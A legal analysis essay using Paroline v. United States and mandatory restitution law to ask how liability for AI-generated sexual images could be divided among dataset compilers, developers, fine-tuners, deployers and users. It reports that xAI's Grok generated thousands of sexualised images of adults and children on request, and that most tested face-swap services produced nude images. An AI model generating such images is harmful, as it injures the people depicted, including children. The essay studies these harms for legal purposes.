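# Mandatory restitution and the Paroline causation standard as a model for dividing responsibility for AI-generated harm among developers

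## The case of Amy and the people behind an AI-generated image

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court addressed how much a man who possessed images of a child's sexual abuse must pay the victim, when thousands of other people possessed the same images. A 1994 federal statute requires judges to order such payments, so the Court had to decide how to determine one offender's share of a loss that many people had caused. Generative AI raises a related problem, because the companies and individuals who contribute to a harmful image may never have dealt with each other. The Court's answer in *Paroline* is one possible model for dividing responsibility among them.

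The victim goes by the pseudonym Amy. Her uncle abused her when she was eight and nine to make the images. He received a 12-year sentence, according to the New York Times, and a court ordered him to pay her about $6,000. Amy had therapy in 1998 and 1999, and by the end her therapist noted that she was "back to normal". She did less well in her teens, and at 17 she learned that strangers were trading the images on the internet. By the time her case reached the Supreme Court, easily thousands of people possessed them. Amy received official notices about the prosecutions, and her lawyer, James Marsh, told the ABA Journal for *Pricing Amy* that it took two days just to open the envelopes from 2006 and 2007.

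One of the possessors, Doyle Randall Paroline, pleaded guilty in a Texas federal court in 2009. He admitted having 150 to 300 images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed Amy. She asked the court to make him pay close to $3.4 million: nearly $3 million for income she would lose and about $500,000 for future treatment and counselling. Marsh filed much the same request almost every time a notice of prosecution arrived. Both sides formally agreed that Amy did not know who Paroline was, and that none of her losses came from knowing anything about him or what he had done. Paroline argued he therefore owed her nothing.

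The trial judge agreed with Paroline, because prosecutors could not show which losses Amy would have avoided if he had never had the images. The federal appeals court instead held him liable for the entire sum. The Supreme Court rejected both results and called for an amount that matched his relative role in causing the losses.

It is easy to see why the lower courts disagreed so widely. Nobody disputed that Amy was suffering, partly because of the traffic in her images. The justices in the majority thought that her trauma would probably have been less if ten people had seen the images instead of thousands. But without any one possessor, as far as anyone can prove, she would need the same therapy and lose the same income. The government's own lawyers conceded that it was practically impossible to know whether her losses would have been slightly lower without one defendant, or ten, or fifty.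 Every possessor can truthfully argue that his own absence would have made no provable difference. Accepting that argument would excuse them all and leave Amy with nothing because too many people wronged her, while rejecting it would make the first man caught who has money pay for the conduct of thousands he never met.

### Restitution, and the rules for sharing a loss

Restitution here means money that a criminal court orders a convicted defendant to pay a victim for losses. It resembles damages in tort, the branch of private law under which an injured person sues whoever wronged her. The victim's loss sets the amount in both cases, but the procedure is quite different. A tort plaintiff chooses whom to sue, can often sue several wrongdoers together, and has to prove her own case. A court orders restitution at the end of a prosecution, in which the government has to prove the amount and the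 judge may have only one of the offenders in the courtroom. The purposes also differ somewhat, since the Supreme Court described restitution as mainly a way to compensate victims, but also as a punishment and a way to make an offender face what he did in concrete terms.

Only a convicted person owes this kind of restitution. This limits how far *Paroline* can apply to AI, because the company that trained a model will usually have no conviction connected with what a stranger did with it. Its liability, if any, would be in tort. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable injury, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. So only *Paroline*'s way of measuring a share might carry over, and another body of law would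 have to establish why a developer owes anything.

In private law, "restitution" can also mean handing back a gain that it would be unjust to keep. Someone who secretly rents out a neighbour's empty flat for $10,000 may have to give her the $10,000, even if she had no plans for the flat and lost nothing. *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data* (Li and Lee, 2026) discusses such claims over AI training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that the company had unjustly enriched itself by training models on their books without permission. The plaintiff in *Millette v. OpenAI* dropped copyright and relied on unjust enrichment alone, arguing that a court could order restitution even where the evidence would not support damages. American courts have often rejected such claims on the ground that copyright law already covers the matter. This sense of restitution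 does not apply to Amy's case, where the order depended on her losses and not on any gain to Paroline.

Before a court can divide a loss, it must find that the defendant caused it, and causation has two parts. A but-for cause is an act without which the harm would not have happened, such as a driver running a red light and hitting a cyclist. A proximate cause is one connected closely enough to the harm, usually because a person could have foreseen it, for the law to hold the actor responsible. The Supreme Court's example of the difference is a victim who needs therapy because of the crime and has a car accident on the way to the therapist. The accident would not have happened without the crime, but it would be strange to make the offender pay the hospital bill. In Amy's case, the Court had little trouble with foreseeability, since anyone can foresee that a trade in such images will injure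 the child who appears in them, but but-for cause was harder to establish.

Other rules apply when several people have caused the same harm. Suppose two careless drivers collide and injure a pedestrian. The pedestrian's losses are $90,000, and a court assigns two thirds of the responsibility to the first driver.

- Under **joint and several liability** each driver owes the whole $90,000. The pedestrian may collect it from either of them, but only once.
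- Under **several liability**, also called proportionate liability, the first driver owes $60,000 and the second $30,000. If the second is bankrupt, she goes without his part.
- **Contribution** is the right of a wrongdoer who has paid too much to recover the excess from the others. If the first driver has paid all $90,000, he can claim $30,000 from the second.

When everyone responsible is in court and able to pay, the pedestrian gets the same amount either way. The choice matters when someone cannot pay or cannot be found. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Paroline*, described it as a choice between placing the risk of loss on the defendants or on the victim. In Amy's case that risk was large because the police will never catch most of the people who have her images.

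### One image, from dataset to website

Suppose a man finds a photograph that a colleague posted of herself, uploads it to an online AI service that promises to "undress" people, and puts the result on a public website. Researchers call such a picture non-consensual intimate imagery. If it shows a child, it is child sexual abuse material, which is produced with much the same techniques.

The man typed one request, but many people had done things earlier that made it work. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a supply chain for generative AI in which companies and users make choices with legal consequences at every stage. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) divides the chain into eight stages, beginning with the people who made the works that later became training data. The paper calls the chain a very good example of the "many hands" problem,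 which is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to.

For the colleague's purposes, the chain starts with whoever compiled the dataset, the huge collection of pictures used to train a model. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research that found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or known child sexual abuse material in general-purpose collections, including LAION-5B and ImageNet. A compiler can screen a collection before publishing it, but some models can produce abusive images even when their training data has been filtered. Once the collection is public, its compiler has little control over who trains a model on a copy.

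The developer picks an architecture, pays for the computing power and trains the base model, which is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer's control after that depends mostly on how it releases them. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for suspicious requests, ask for proof of age or identity, and cut off a customer, including one that has built its own product on the model. Ramakrishnan considers these safeguards decidedly imperfect but still substantial. In an open release, anyone can download and copy the weights and, with modest technical skill, remove the safeguards through further training. The developer cannot take the weights back. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, note that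 open-weight developers often collect contact details and require people to accept a use policy before the download. These developers then have a record of who has the model but cannot control what those people do with it.

A fine-tuner adapts the base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. One popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), produces a small add-on file that people can make with a few pictures and consumer hardware, and share separately from the base model. With the right examples, a LoRA can adapt a general image model to produce nudity or the face of one particular woman. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants on public platforms, most of them sexual. The fine-tuner chooses the examples and so, in effect, the purpose, which makes the fine-tuner the first person in the chain likely to have had this sort of image in mind. The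 platforms that store these files have some control too, but users can move banned files elsewhere. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

The deployer offers a model to the public as a service. It may be a large company with a chatbot or the anonymous operator of a "nudifier" app. The photograph, the request and the resulting picture all pass through its system, so it can block any of them. Mai and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services for nude images. About 70 percent complied. The others had some kind of guardrail that led to a refusal, so refusing is evidently feasible.

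The user picks the victim, supplies her photograph and asks for the image. Nobody else in this example needs to know that she exists. American legislators have concentrated on users. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target those who supply the technology.

The website where he posts the picture affects how many people see it and for how long, though the site played no part in creating it. Since May 2026 the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Visitors who save the picture and pass it on are the nearest counterpart to Paroline himself, and the model is no longer involved by that stage.

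In practice these roles often overlap. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, observe that a developer often puts its base model into its own application and so becomes the only participant in the chain. The Grok incident came close to this situation. In late December 2025, users of the social network X prompted Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and it produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children. xAI had trained the model and ran the chatbot, which posted the images directly on X. X was part of the same corporate group as xAI, so a victim can find the developer, the deployer and the host within that group.

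At the opposite end are images made by combining parts from different sources. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general tool for repainting areas of a picture, which somebody combines with a LoRA of a specific person. Neither is a generator of abusive images by itself, and there is no settled method for measuring how much each contributes. Even identifying the parts can be hard, because people who share AI-generated images rarely disclose how they made them, and the evidence on whether invisible watermarks survive fine-tuning is mixed. Nudifier sites generally do not name the model they run on, so a victim who has found the app may still be unable to identify the model's developer. Yet *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on copyright, points out that one actor's decisions can affect the liability of another far away in the chain.

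Paroline was one of thousands of people who had done roughly the same thing with the same files. Perhaps half a dozen parties had a part in the colleague's picture. They did different things, some of them lawful and useful in nearly every other case, and had very different power to prevent it. The colleague's loss is as real as Amy's, and several of these parties can say, as Paroline did, that she would have suffered it without them. The question is whether a rule the Supreme Court made for thousands of possessors can divide responsibility among them.

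## What mandatory restitution requires and what triggers it

Amy's claim rested on a provision that Congress passed in September 1994 as part of the Violence Against Women Act, now section 2259 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under it, a court "shall order restitution for any offense under this chapter". That chapter, number 110, concerns the sexual exploitation of children. It covers people who make, distribute, receive or merely possess sexual images of a child, so Paroline fell under it although he had never met Amy.

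### From conviction to payment

A guilty plea like Paroline's counts as the required conviction. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, states in *Restitution in Federal Criminal Cases* that the usual rule is that the defendant owes all the losses that proximately resulted from the crime of conviction, "no more and no less". If prosecutors drop a charge in a plea bargain, the defendant normally doesn't owe restitution for the losses tied to that charge unless the bargain provides for it.

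Restitution also requires a victim, meaning an individual harmed by a crime in the chapter. A parent or guardian can claim for a child, but the defendant may not act as the child's representative, a sensible precaution since the abuser may be a relative.

The judge then works out what the victim has lost. The United States Code Annotated (2010), an edition for lawyers, has the list as it stood when Paroline's case was in the courts:

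- medical care, including psychiatric and psychological care
- physical and occupational therapy or rehabilitation
- necessary transport, temporary housing and child care
- lost income
- attorneys' fees and other costs
- any other losses suffered "as a proximate result of the offense"

These are all financial losses. A tort plaintiff can usually also seek damages for pain and humiliation, but Amy's $3.4 million consisted of lost income and treatment costs. Once the judge had a figure for the losses, the order had to be for the "full amount".

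The words "proximate result" appeared only in the last item on the list, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Amy's case, read them as limiting that item alone. On that reading, a possessor owed Amy's therapy bills and lost income in full, and prosecutors did not have to show that he had proximately caused them. The court therefore held Paroline liable for the entire sum. The Supreme Court disagreed and applied the requirement to every item. When Congress rewrote the section in 2018, it moved the words to the front so that they plainly apply to every item.

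Congress also barred judges from refusing to order restitution because the defendant is poor or because the victim has insurance or another source of compensation. A judge cannot order restitution and then excuse the defendant from paying it (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

A defendant's poverty affects how fast he pays. The 1994 version of section 2259 had its own payment rules, which let a judge make a nominal award if the defendant could not afford more. Congress removed those rules in 1996 and required judges to follow section 3664, the common procedure for federal restitution. Under section 3664, the judge sets the amount without regard to the defendant's finances, then sets a payment schedule based on his assets, likely earnings and other obligations. The schedule can call for a lump sum, instalments, payment in kind or, for someone with almost nothing, small periodic payments.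 A man who owes $500,000 and pays $50 a month would need more than 800 years to clear the debt, so the victim would receive very little of it.

Under Section 3664, if more than one defendant in a case contributed to a victim's loss, the judge may also hold each liable for all of it or divide it among them. This would be useful if the possessors of Amy's images stood trial together, but prosecutors generally bring such cases separately, in different courts and years.

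The government must prove the loss by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its figure is more likely right than wrong. It must also notify every victim it has identified and tell her that she may submit her own assessment. According to *Liability for Mass Sexual Abuse* (Keren-Paz and Wright, 2018), prosecutors have in practice shifted much of this work to the victims. They rely on the victim's own calculation and do not pursue a claim unless she actively supports it.

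Mandatory restitution is far from automatic. A judge must order it once there is a conviction, an identified victim and a proved loss, but someone has to establish all three. Amy's images had turned up in more than 3,200 criminal cases by July 2009, yet by April 2014 she had restitution orders in only about 180. Some of the 3,200 were state prosecutions, to which section 2259 does not apply, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, Keren-Paz and Wright attribute most of her failures to the lack of a lawyer before 2008. Until James Marsh began filing claims for her that year, courts almost never awarded restitution against possessors. Even when victims did ask, only 12 to 13 percent of requests against distributors and possessors succeeded before *Paroline*, according to research by Isra Bhatty that Keren-Paz and Wright cite.

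### Is restitution a punishment?

Whether restitution counts as punishment matters because the Constitution limits how the government may punish people, and most of those limits do not apply to private damages.

In 2014, the *Paroline* majority raised, without deciding, whether restitution could violate the Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment, which bars financial penalties grossly out of proportion to the offence. The justices reasoned that the clause may apply because restitution is partly punitive. They saw a real question whether it would be excessive to charge one possessor millions of dollars for losses that thousands of people had caused, and this concern was one of their reasons for limiting what Paroline owed.

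Keren-Paz and Wright think the remark was a mistake. They argue that the precedents the Court cited do not support it. They also argue that if deterrence as a side effect made an order a punishment, every award of damages would be one, because nearly any order to pay compensation may deter people. They would ask instead whether the order exceeds the victim's actual losses. If it does not, they see no constitutional problem, however large the sum.

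The Supreme Court considered restitution again in *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026). Holsey Ellingburg robbed a bank before Congress passed the Mandatory Victims Restitution Act of 1996, the general statute for violent and property crimes, but a judge sentenced him under the Act and ordered him to pay $7,567.25. Decades later, with the debt still unpaid, he argued that this violated the Ex Post Facto Clause, which forbids the government to increase a punishment after the crime. The appeals court rejected his argument because it did not consider restitution under the Act to be punishment.

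All nine justices disagreed with the appeals court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion relied on the statute's structure. The Act calls restitution a "penalty", and only a convicted defendant can owe it. A judge imposes it at sentencing, where the opposing party is the government, not the victim, and for some minor offences it can be the entire sentence. A defendant who fails to pay can be imprisoned. The Act is also meant to compensate victims, but Kavanaugh took that to show only that Congress wanted both to punish offenders and to compensate victims.

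*Ellingburg* concerned the 1996 Act and did not decide the status of section 2259, but section 2259 would probably be treated the same way. Like the 1996 Act, it is in the criminal title of the U.S. Code and requires a conviction, and it borrows its enforcement procedure from the general statute. Its opening sentence provides for restitution "in addition to any other civil or criminal penalty", which suggests that restitution is a penalty too. Kavanaugh also cited *Paroline* as a case in which the Court had already described restitution as punishment. If section 2259 is punitive, judges cannot apply later increases, such as the $3,000 minimum Congress added in 2018, to earlier crimes.

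This goes against Keren-Paz and Wright on criminal restitution, since an order limited to actual losses can evidently still be punishment. But it also answers their larger fear, because the Court looked at who brings the case, what has to happen first and what follows if the defendant does not pay. It did not reason that compensation becomes punishment because it deters. A victim cannot start or settle the restitution process, and the opinion treats this as a key difference from a civil case. Ordinary damages meet nearly none of these criteria for punishment. The opinion also allows that a restitution statute could be civil.

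One of the reasons for the *Paroline* rule therefore does not apply to civil liability for AI developers. The majority limited Paroline's debt partly because a criminal court was about to punish him, but a woman who sues a developer for her losses is not punishing anyone. In 1989, in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco Disposal*, the Court held that the Excessive Fines Clause does not apply even to punitive damages in lawsuits between private parties. A legislature could still decide that developers should pay only a share of the losses, but it would need another reason, such as fairness between wrongdoers or the effect on useful products.

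Criminal restitution and civil compensation also differ in whether they can apply to past conduct. Congress could not use new criminal restitution to make developers pay for harm from models they had released years earlier, but a civil compensation law would have a much better chance of being upheld. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately in *Ellingburg* that the Court should give less weight to whether a legislature calls a law civil. In his view, "punishment" for a "crime" originally covered any coercive penalty for a public wrong. Under that reading, which only two justices have endorsed, a scheme in which a regulator collected money from developers for past releases might be open to challenge.

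A civil plaintiff also loses the help of a conviction, which in a restitution case has already established that the defendant did something wrong.

Federal law already has one civil claim designed for victims like Amy. As Keren-Paz and Wright describe it, a victim who suffers personal injury from a child pornography offence can sue the offender. Since 2018 she has been able to take a fixed $150,000 in place of her actual damages, plus the costs of the suit. With a fixed sum, nobody has to work out what fraction of her suffering this defendant caused, but the sum may bear little relation to that fraction.

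### Which synthetic images of children have a victim

Section 2259 requires a harmed individual, and an AI-generated image may not have one. The clearest case of harm to an individual is a picture in which someone has used software to put a real child's face on a naked body or to remove the clothes from her photograph. Courts call these morphed images. The least clear case is a photorealistic picture of a child who has never existed.

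American law treats the two differently because of free speech. CHILD USA's *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM*, which covers research up to October 2024, traces the difference to *New York v. Ferber* (1982). In that case, the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children, even those that were not legally obscene, chiefly because making and circulating them harms the children. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor. The Court struck this extension down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It did not rule on morphed images, but remarked that they are closer to the images in *Ferber* because they affect the interests of actual children.

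Federal appeals courts have since generally upheld convictions for morphed images. The Ninth Circuit, for example, reasoned that the existence of such images harms identifiable children psychologically and that their circulation damages the children's reputations. The court was writing about free speech, but by the same reasoning these children are also the harmed individuals that section 2259 requires.

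*Doe v. Boland* (2012), one of the decisions that CHILD USA cites, shows that courts can award money for the harm. Dean Boland, a lawyer who worked as an expert witness, altered innocent stock photographs of two young girls into sexual images for use in defending people accused of child pornography offences. The girls' families sued him under the civil provisions, and the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $300,000, or $150,000 for each girl, although nobody had physically abused either of them to make the pictures. Because $150,000 was the statutory minimum, the families did not have to prove therapy bills or lost income, as they would have had to in a restitution hearing.

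Restitution is much harder to apply to wholly synthetic images. In 2003 Congress tried again to cover such images by including computer-generated ones that are "indistinguishable" from pictures of real minors. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that wording. Even if a conviction under it stands, there is no real child with therapy costs or lost income to compensate. Prosecutors can also charge the maker under section 1466A, which covers obscene images of child sexual abuse, but section 2259 does not apply to that offense because Congress put it in the obscenity chapter.

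An intermediate case arises because some models had photographs of real abuse among their training data. A survivor shown in those photographs might argue that every image from such a model exploits her. CHILD USA says the law on using real abuse images in training data is unclear. If her face is recognisable in a generated image, she is in much the same position as the girls in *Boland*. Otherwise, she would have to link her losses to one user's crime when her pictures were among millions used to train the model, and it is difficult to see how she could.

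The law defines an identifiable minor as a real person whom others could recognise from their face or another distinctive feature, but prosecutors do not have to prove who that person is. They can therefore convict someone over an altered picture of a real child who is never named, and no one will claim the restitution to which that child has a legal right.

Once there is a victim, the amount of restitution depends on the charge. Since 2018, section 2259 has had two rules. For "trafficking in child pornography", which includes simple possession, a defendant owes an amount reflecting his relative role in causing the victim's losses. For every other offence in the chapter, he owes the full amount. In Utah, a man had about 20 photographs of children aged 12 to 17 on his phone, altered to make them look naked. He pleaded guilty to possession and received five years in prison, according to the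 U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026). Any restitution would follow the relative-role rule. The announcement does not mention any, which is weak evidence that there was none. The department did report $18,000 in restitution when it announced the sentence of a man in Ohio for receiving and distributing abuse images in March 2026.

The definition of trafficking has a gap that matters for AI. It covers the first five paragraphs of section 2252A(a), the main list of child pornography offences, but not paragraph (7), which makes it a crime to distribute an altered image of an identifiable minor or to produce one with intent to distribute it. Paragraph (7) is in chapter 110 but outside the definition, so the full-amount rule appears to apply. Someone who sends out an altered picture of a classmate would then owe all the losses his offence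 proximately caused. But prosecutors could instead charge the same act under paragraph (2) as distributing child pornography, and he would then owe only an amount reflecting his relative role. This reading follows from the text, but a court might well resist a result that depends so heavily on the prosecutor's choice of charge.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and images of adults

None of this helps the colleague in the earlier example, because she is an adult. Her claim to restitution comes from the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the same law that requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. The Act also makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery" online, meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. For an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent to publication and that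 the publisher intended or caused harm. The image must also neither be a matter of public concern nor show something she voluntarily exposed in public. Making the image and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act.

The Act says a court must order restitution "in the same manner as under section 2264" for publishing real images or digital forgeries, but this does not cover threats. A man who uses a forgery to blackmail a woman but never publishes it can go to prison for up to 18 months, and the Act gives her no restitution.

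Section 2264 (*Restitution*, 2015) comes from the same 1994 law as section 2259 and covers victims of domestic violence and stalking. Its list of losses is almost the same, with a few additions such as the cost of obtaining a protection order and veterinary care for the victim's pet. The defendant owes the full amount. In a cyberstalking case, the Third Circuit explained that a loss in the final, catch-all category must be a direct and foreseeable result of the crime. The colleague's recoverable losses could include therapy and perhaps wages, if she lost her job because of the picture.

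Her position in the civil courts is less certain. Since 2022, federal law has allowed people to sue over the disclosure of their intimate images, but Congress did not expressly include altered images. The Congressional Research Service says in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* that it is unsettled whether the law covers them.

The Act also leaves out images that count as child pornography or fall under section 1466A, presumably because other criminal laws already cover them. The first conviction under the Act suggests this exclusion can leave some victims without mandatory restitution. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, sent at least six women harassing messages that included real and AI-generated nude images of them. He also put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries and producing obscene images of child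 sexual abuse, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, WHIO-TV reported. Section 2264 governs restitution for the first two charges. The third, an obscenity offence outside chapter 110, appears to be the one that concerns the boys. Neither section 2259 nor the new Act seems to require restitution for them on that charge, even though they are real and recognisable children. The judge could still order it under the general restitution statutes, which give judges discretion over other federal crimes.

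WHIO-TV's account of the sentence does not mention restitution, but the judge may still have ordered it, since section 3664 allows a judge to set the amount up to 90 days after sentencing. Other cases have followed, and Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) cites the news site Court Watch's count of three successful federal prosecutions over manipulated images by July. No published account of these prosecutions has yet recorded a restitution order under the Act, so it is not known how judges will value the harm from a forgery.

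Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. The women have a right to restitution only from him, because he is the convicted publisher.

The Act may eventually raise Amy's problem again, even in cases that don't involve developers. If hundreds of people repost the same forgery, each may be guilty of publishing it, and each can argue that the woman would have lost her job without their repost. The judge would have to apply section 2264, whose wording on losses is nearly the same as that of section 2259 when *Paroline* reached the Supreme Court. Congress has not added a relative-role rule or a minimum payment to section 2264. *Paroline* would be the obvious precedent, and the judge would first have to decide whether any one reposter had caused her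 loss at all.

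## Causation when no single contributor was necessary

A judge deciding whether one reposter or one possessor caused a victim's loss can choose among several legal tests of causation. These tests all give the same answer in ordinary cases but different answers in Amy's case, and the justices in *Paroline* disagreed about what Paroline owed partly because they disagreed about what he had caused.

### The two standard tests

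Courts start with the but-for test. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, breaks it into four steps. The judge identifies the injury, identifies the wrongful conduct, imagines the same events with only that conduct corrected, and asks whether the victim would probably have avoided the injury. Robertson thinks this matches how people ordinarily talk about causes. Someone who drops a shoe and asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether the other person would have stayed asleep if the shoe hadn't dropped.

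Justice Antonin Scalia (2014) made the same point in *Burrage v. United States* with a baseball game in which the visiting team hits a home run in the first inning. If the visitors win 1–0, everyone would agree that the home run produced the victory. If they win 5–2, it would be odd to say so, because they would have won without it.

Paroline's offence resembles the home run in the 5–2 game, because thousands of other people would still have had Amy's images without him. Her uncle is a but-for cause, since the images would not exist without him, and the first distributor probably is too. But-for causation at least cannot be proved for a late possessor, and the majority went no further than that. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that Amy would have suffered all of her losses even without Paroline.

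The best-known exception covers causes that are each sufficient on their own. If two people light separate fires, each large enough to destroy a house, and the fires reach it together, each person can say that the house would have burned anyway. Courts generally hold both responsible. Scalia's example is a man who dies of simultaneous stab and gunshot wounds, either of which would have killed him. The exception doesn't help Amy, because one man with two pictures could not have caused all the losses she suffered from the whole traffic in her images. Keren-Paz and Wright think that knowing of even a single viewer would seriously distress a victim, but they agree that it would be very unlikely to cause harm as severe as hers. The majority also saw no practical way to identify a smaller loss that Paroline's conduct alone would have been enough to cause.

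### Treating the group as the cause

Courts faced this problem long before the internet, mostly in water pollution cases. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, 26 mill owners each discharged a "merely nominal" amount of pollution into a creek. Together, the discharges left the creek stinking and useless. As Robertson reads the case, the court believed that no single mill made a noticeable difference, so none was a but-for cause. The court still held the owners liable. Each knew that the others were also polluting the creek and that the combined result would ruin the plaintiff's property, and the court was willing to infer from this that they had acted together.

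Robertson calls this "deemed concerted action". In a genuine case of concerted action, for example, eight boys play a dangerous game of throwing rocks, and one rock hits a bystander, but nobody knows who threw it. The law treats the boys as a unit because each either threw the rock or encouraged whoever did. Justice Sotomayor thought that people who trade abuse images also act in concert, since they take part in a common network and know what the others are doing. The majority replied that Paroline had had no contact with most of them. That reply is incomplete because the New York court did not require any contact between the mill owners. But finding joint action among thousands of strangers around the world takes a more generous inference than finding it among 26 businesses on one creek. Keren-Paz and Wright do not resolve the point.

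The 1984 edition of *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, a leading treatise, proposed a rule that does not depend on any inferred agreement. Under this aggregate but-for test, each person's conduct counts as a cause if the group's conduct as a whole was a but-for cause of the harm and applying the but-for test to each member separately would excuse them all. On its face, the test covers Paroline, because Amy would not have suffered these losses without the traffic in her images, but each possessor can argue that she would have suffered them without him.

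It is difficult to decide who belongs to the group. Paroline pointed out that if it includes the first distributor, the second condition fails, because the ordinary but-for test would not excuse that person. Amy could answer by limiting the group to later possessors, but then the test works only because the group was chosen to satisfy it. The test can also count people who did nothing as causes. Suppose the group consists of all the later possessors of Amy's images and a man who has only ever collected stamps. Without the conduct of everyone in this group, Amy would have been spared most of her losses, and removing any one member makes no provable difference, so the test counts the stamp collector as a cause of her trauma.

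Keren-Paz and Wright identify a further flaw. The aggregate test can count an act as a cause even when something else cut off its effect. If one man poisons a traveller's water and another shoots the traveller before he drinks, the traveller would have lived if neither man had acted but would have died if only one had. Under the aggregate test the poisoner caused the death, although the traveller never drank the poison.

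### Three people and a car

The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes influential summaries of American case law called Restatements. In its third Restatement of Torts, section 26 states the but-for test and section 27 covers multiple sufficient causes. A comment to section 27 extends the idea to "multiple sufficient causal sets", with an example that the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Paroline*. Three people independently lean on a car at the same moment, and it rolls off a cliff. None of them pushed hard enough to move it alone, but any two of them together did.

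Suppose the car moves when the total force reaches 100 units, and A, B and C each push with 50.

- Under the but-for test, A is not a cause, because B and C supply 100 units without A. The same goes for B and C.
- A is not independently sufficient either, since 50 units would leave the car where it was.
- Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that actually existed. A and B together are a sufficient set. Take A out and only 50 units remain, so A was necessary to that set. B and C qualify in the same way.

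A fourth person, D, who stands beside the car and does nothing, is not a cause under NESS, because any set that is sufficient with him in it is also sufficient without him. The aggregate but-for test cannot exclude D so easily, because he can be counted in a group whose combined conduct sent the car over. NESS requires a link between the harm and each individual, which is why Keren-Paz and Wright object so strongly to treating the two tests as versions of one idea. Wright has an interest in the matter, having long advocated NESS and advised Amy's lawyers without charge.

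To apply NESS to Amy's case, suppose that knowing of 500 viewers would have been enough to cause losses as great as hers. The number is invented, but Keren-Paz and Wright think that a victim's distress rises steeply with the first viewers and then levels off. Paroline and any 499 other possessors form a sufficient set. Without him the set is no longer sufficient, so he is a cause, even though thousands of others could replace him in it. The same reasoning makes every other possessor a cause.

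Keren-Paz and Wright report that most tort scholars accept NESS, but courts have been slower to do so. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), discussing whether people could sue over COVID-19 infections, said that the multiple-sufficient-causes approach was seldom used and that the American Law Institute was under pressure to drop it. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts chose the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes, moving away from an older and vaguer rule that asked whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

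Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that the causal-set idea allows a court to find causation where the conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient. That is true, but it also describes the conduct of A, B and C, so the objection needs a reason why all three should escape liability. Robertson suggests one when he says that people think about sufficiency when they predict ("Will this fuel get me to the next station?") and about necessity when they look back and assign causes. This seems right as an account of how people talk about the dropped shoe, but it is much less convincing for the car, where most people looking back would surely say that the three who leaned on it sent it over.

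### Is aggregate causation a legal fiction?

The *Paroline* majority called the alternatives to the but-for test "a kind of legal fiction or construct", because an act that was neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome did not, strictly speaking, cause it. The majority was still willing to use these tests, because it would be absurd to deny someone a remedy just because many wrongdoers had hurt them rather than one. But a court that regards a rule as a useful fiction will want to limit it. The majority said that treating Paroline as a cause of everything Amy had lost "stretches the fiction of aggregate causation to its breaking point".

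Keren-Paz and Wright think the majority's reasoning was backwards. They argue that no act is ever sufficient by itself. A fire needs oxygen, and the car went over the cliff partly because of the slope and the lack of a guard rail. If A, B and C are not causes, nothing that anyone did explains why the car moved. They agree that the aggregate but-for test is a fiction, "and a bad one", but say that NESS describes real causation and that the Court failed to distinguish the two.

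They are right about the car. The majority gave no argument for its premise that a cause must be either necessary or sufficient, and its example from the Restatement is a good reason to doubt that premise. But Amy's case differs in one important way, because it is less obvious how Paroline's viewing reached her than how A's push reaches the car.

The victim's losses came from knowing that strangers were looking at images of her and fearing that she would meet one of them, but she did not know who Paroline was. Keren-Paz and Wright respond that his name is irrelevant because her distress concerned a large, indeterminate crowd of viewers that included him. The majority reasoned similarly that the trade in her images caused her losses and that he was part of that trade. But someone can belong to a group without contributing to what it does, like a choir member who only mouths the words.

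Amy's distress came from learning how widely the images had spread, including through her discovery at 17 and the notices that kept arriving afterwards. If a possessor copied the files in secret, shared them with nobody and was never discovered, Amy would have believed the same things without him. It is therefore hard to see how he belongs to the set of conditions that produced her beliefs. Keren-Paz and Wright suggest that people who view the images later could count as causes of her earlier distress, because she expected such people. Her expectation did hurt her, but someone who had not yet viewed the images can't have produced it.

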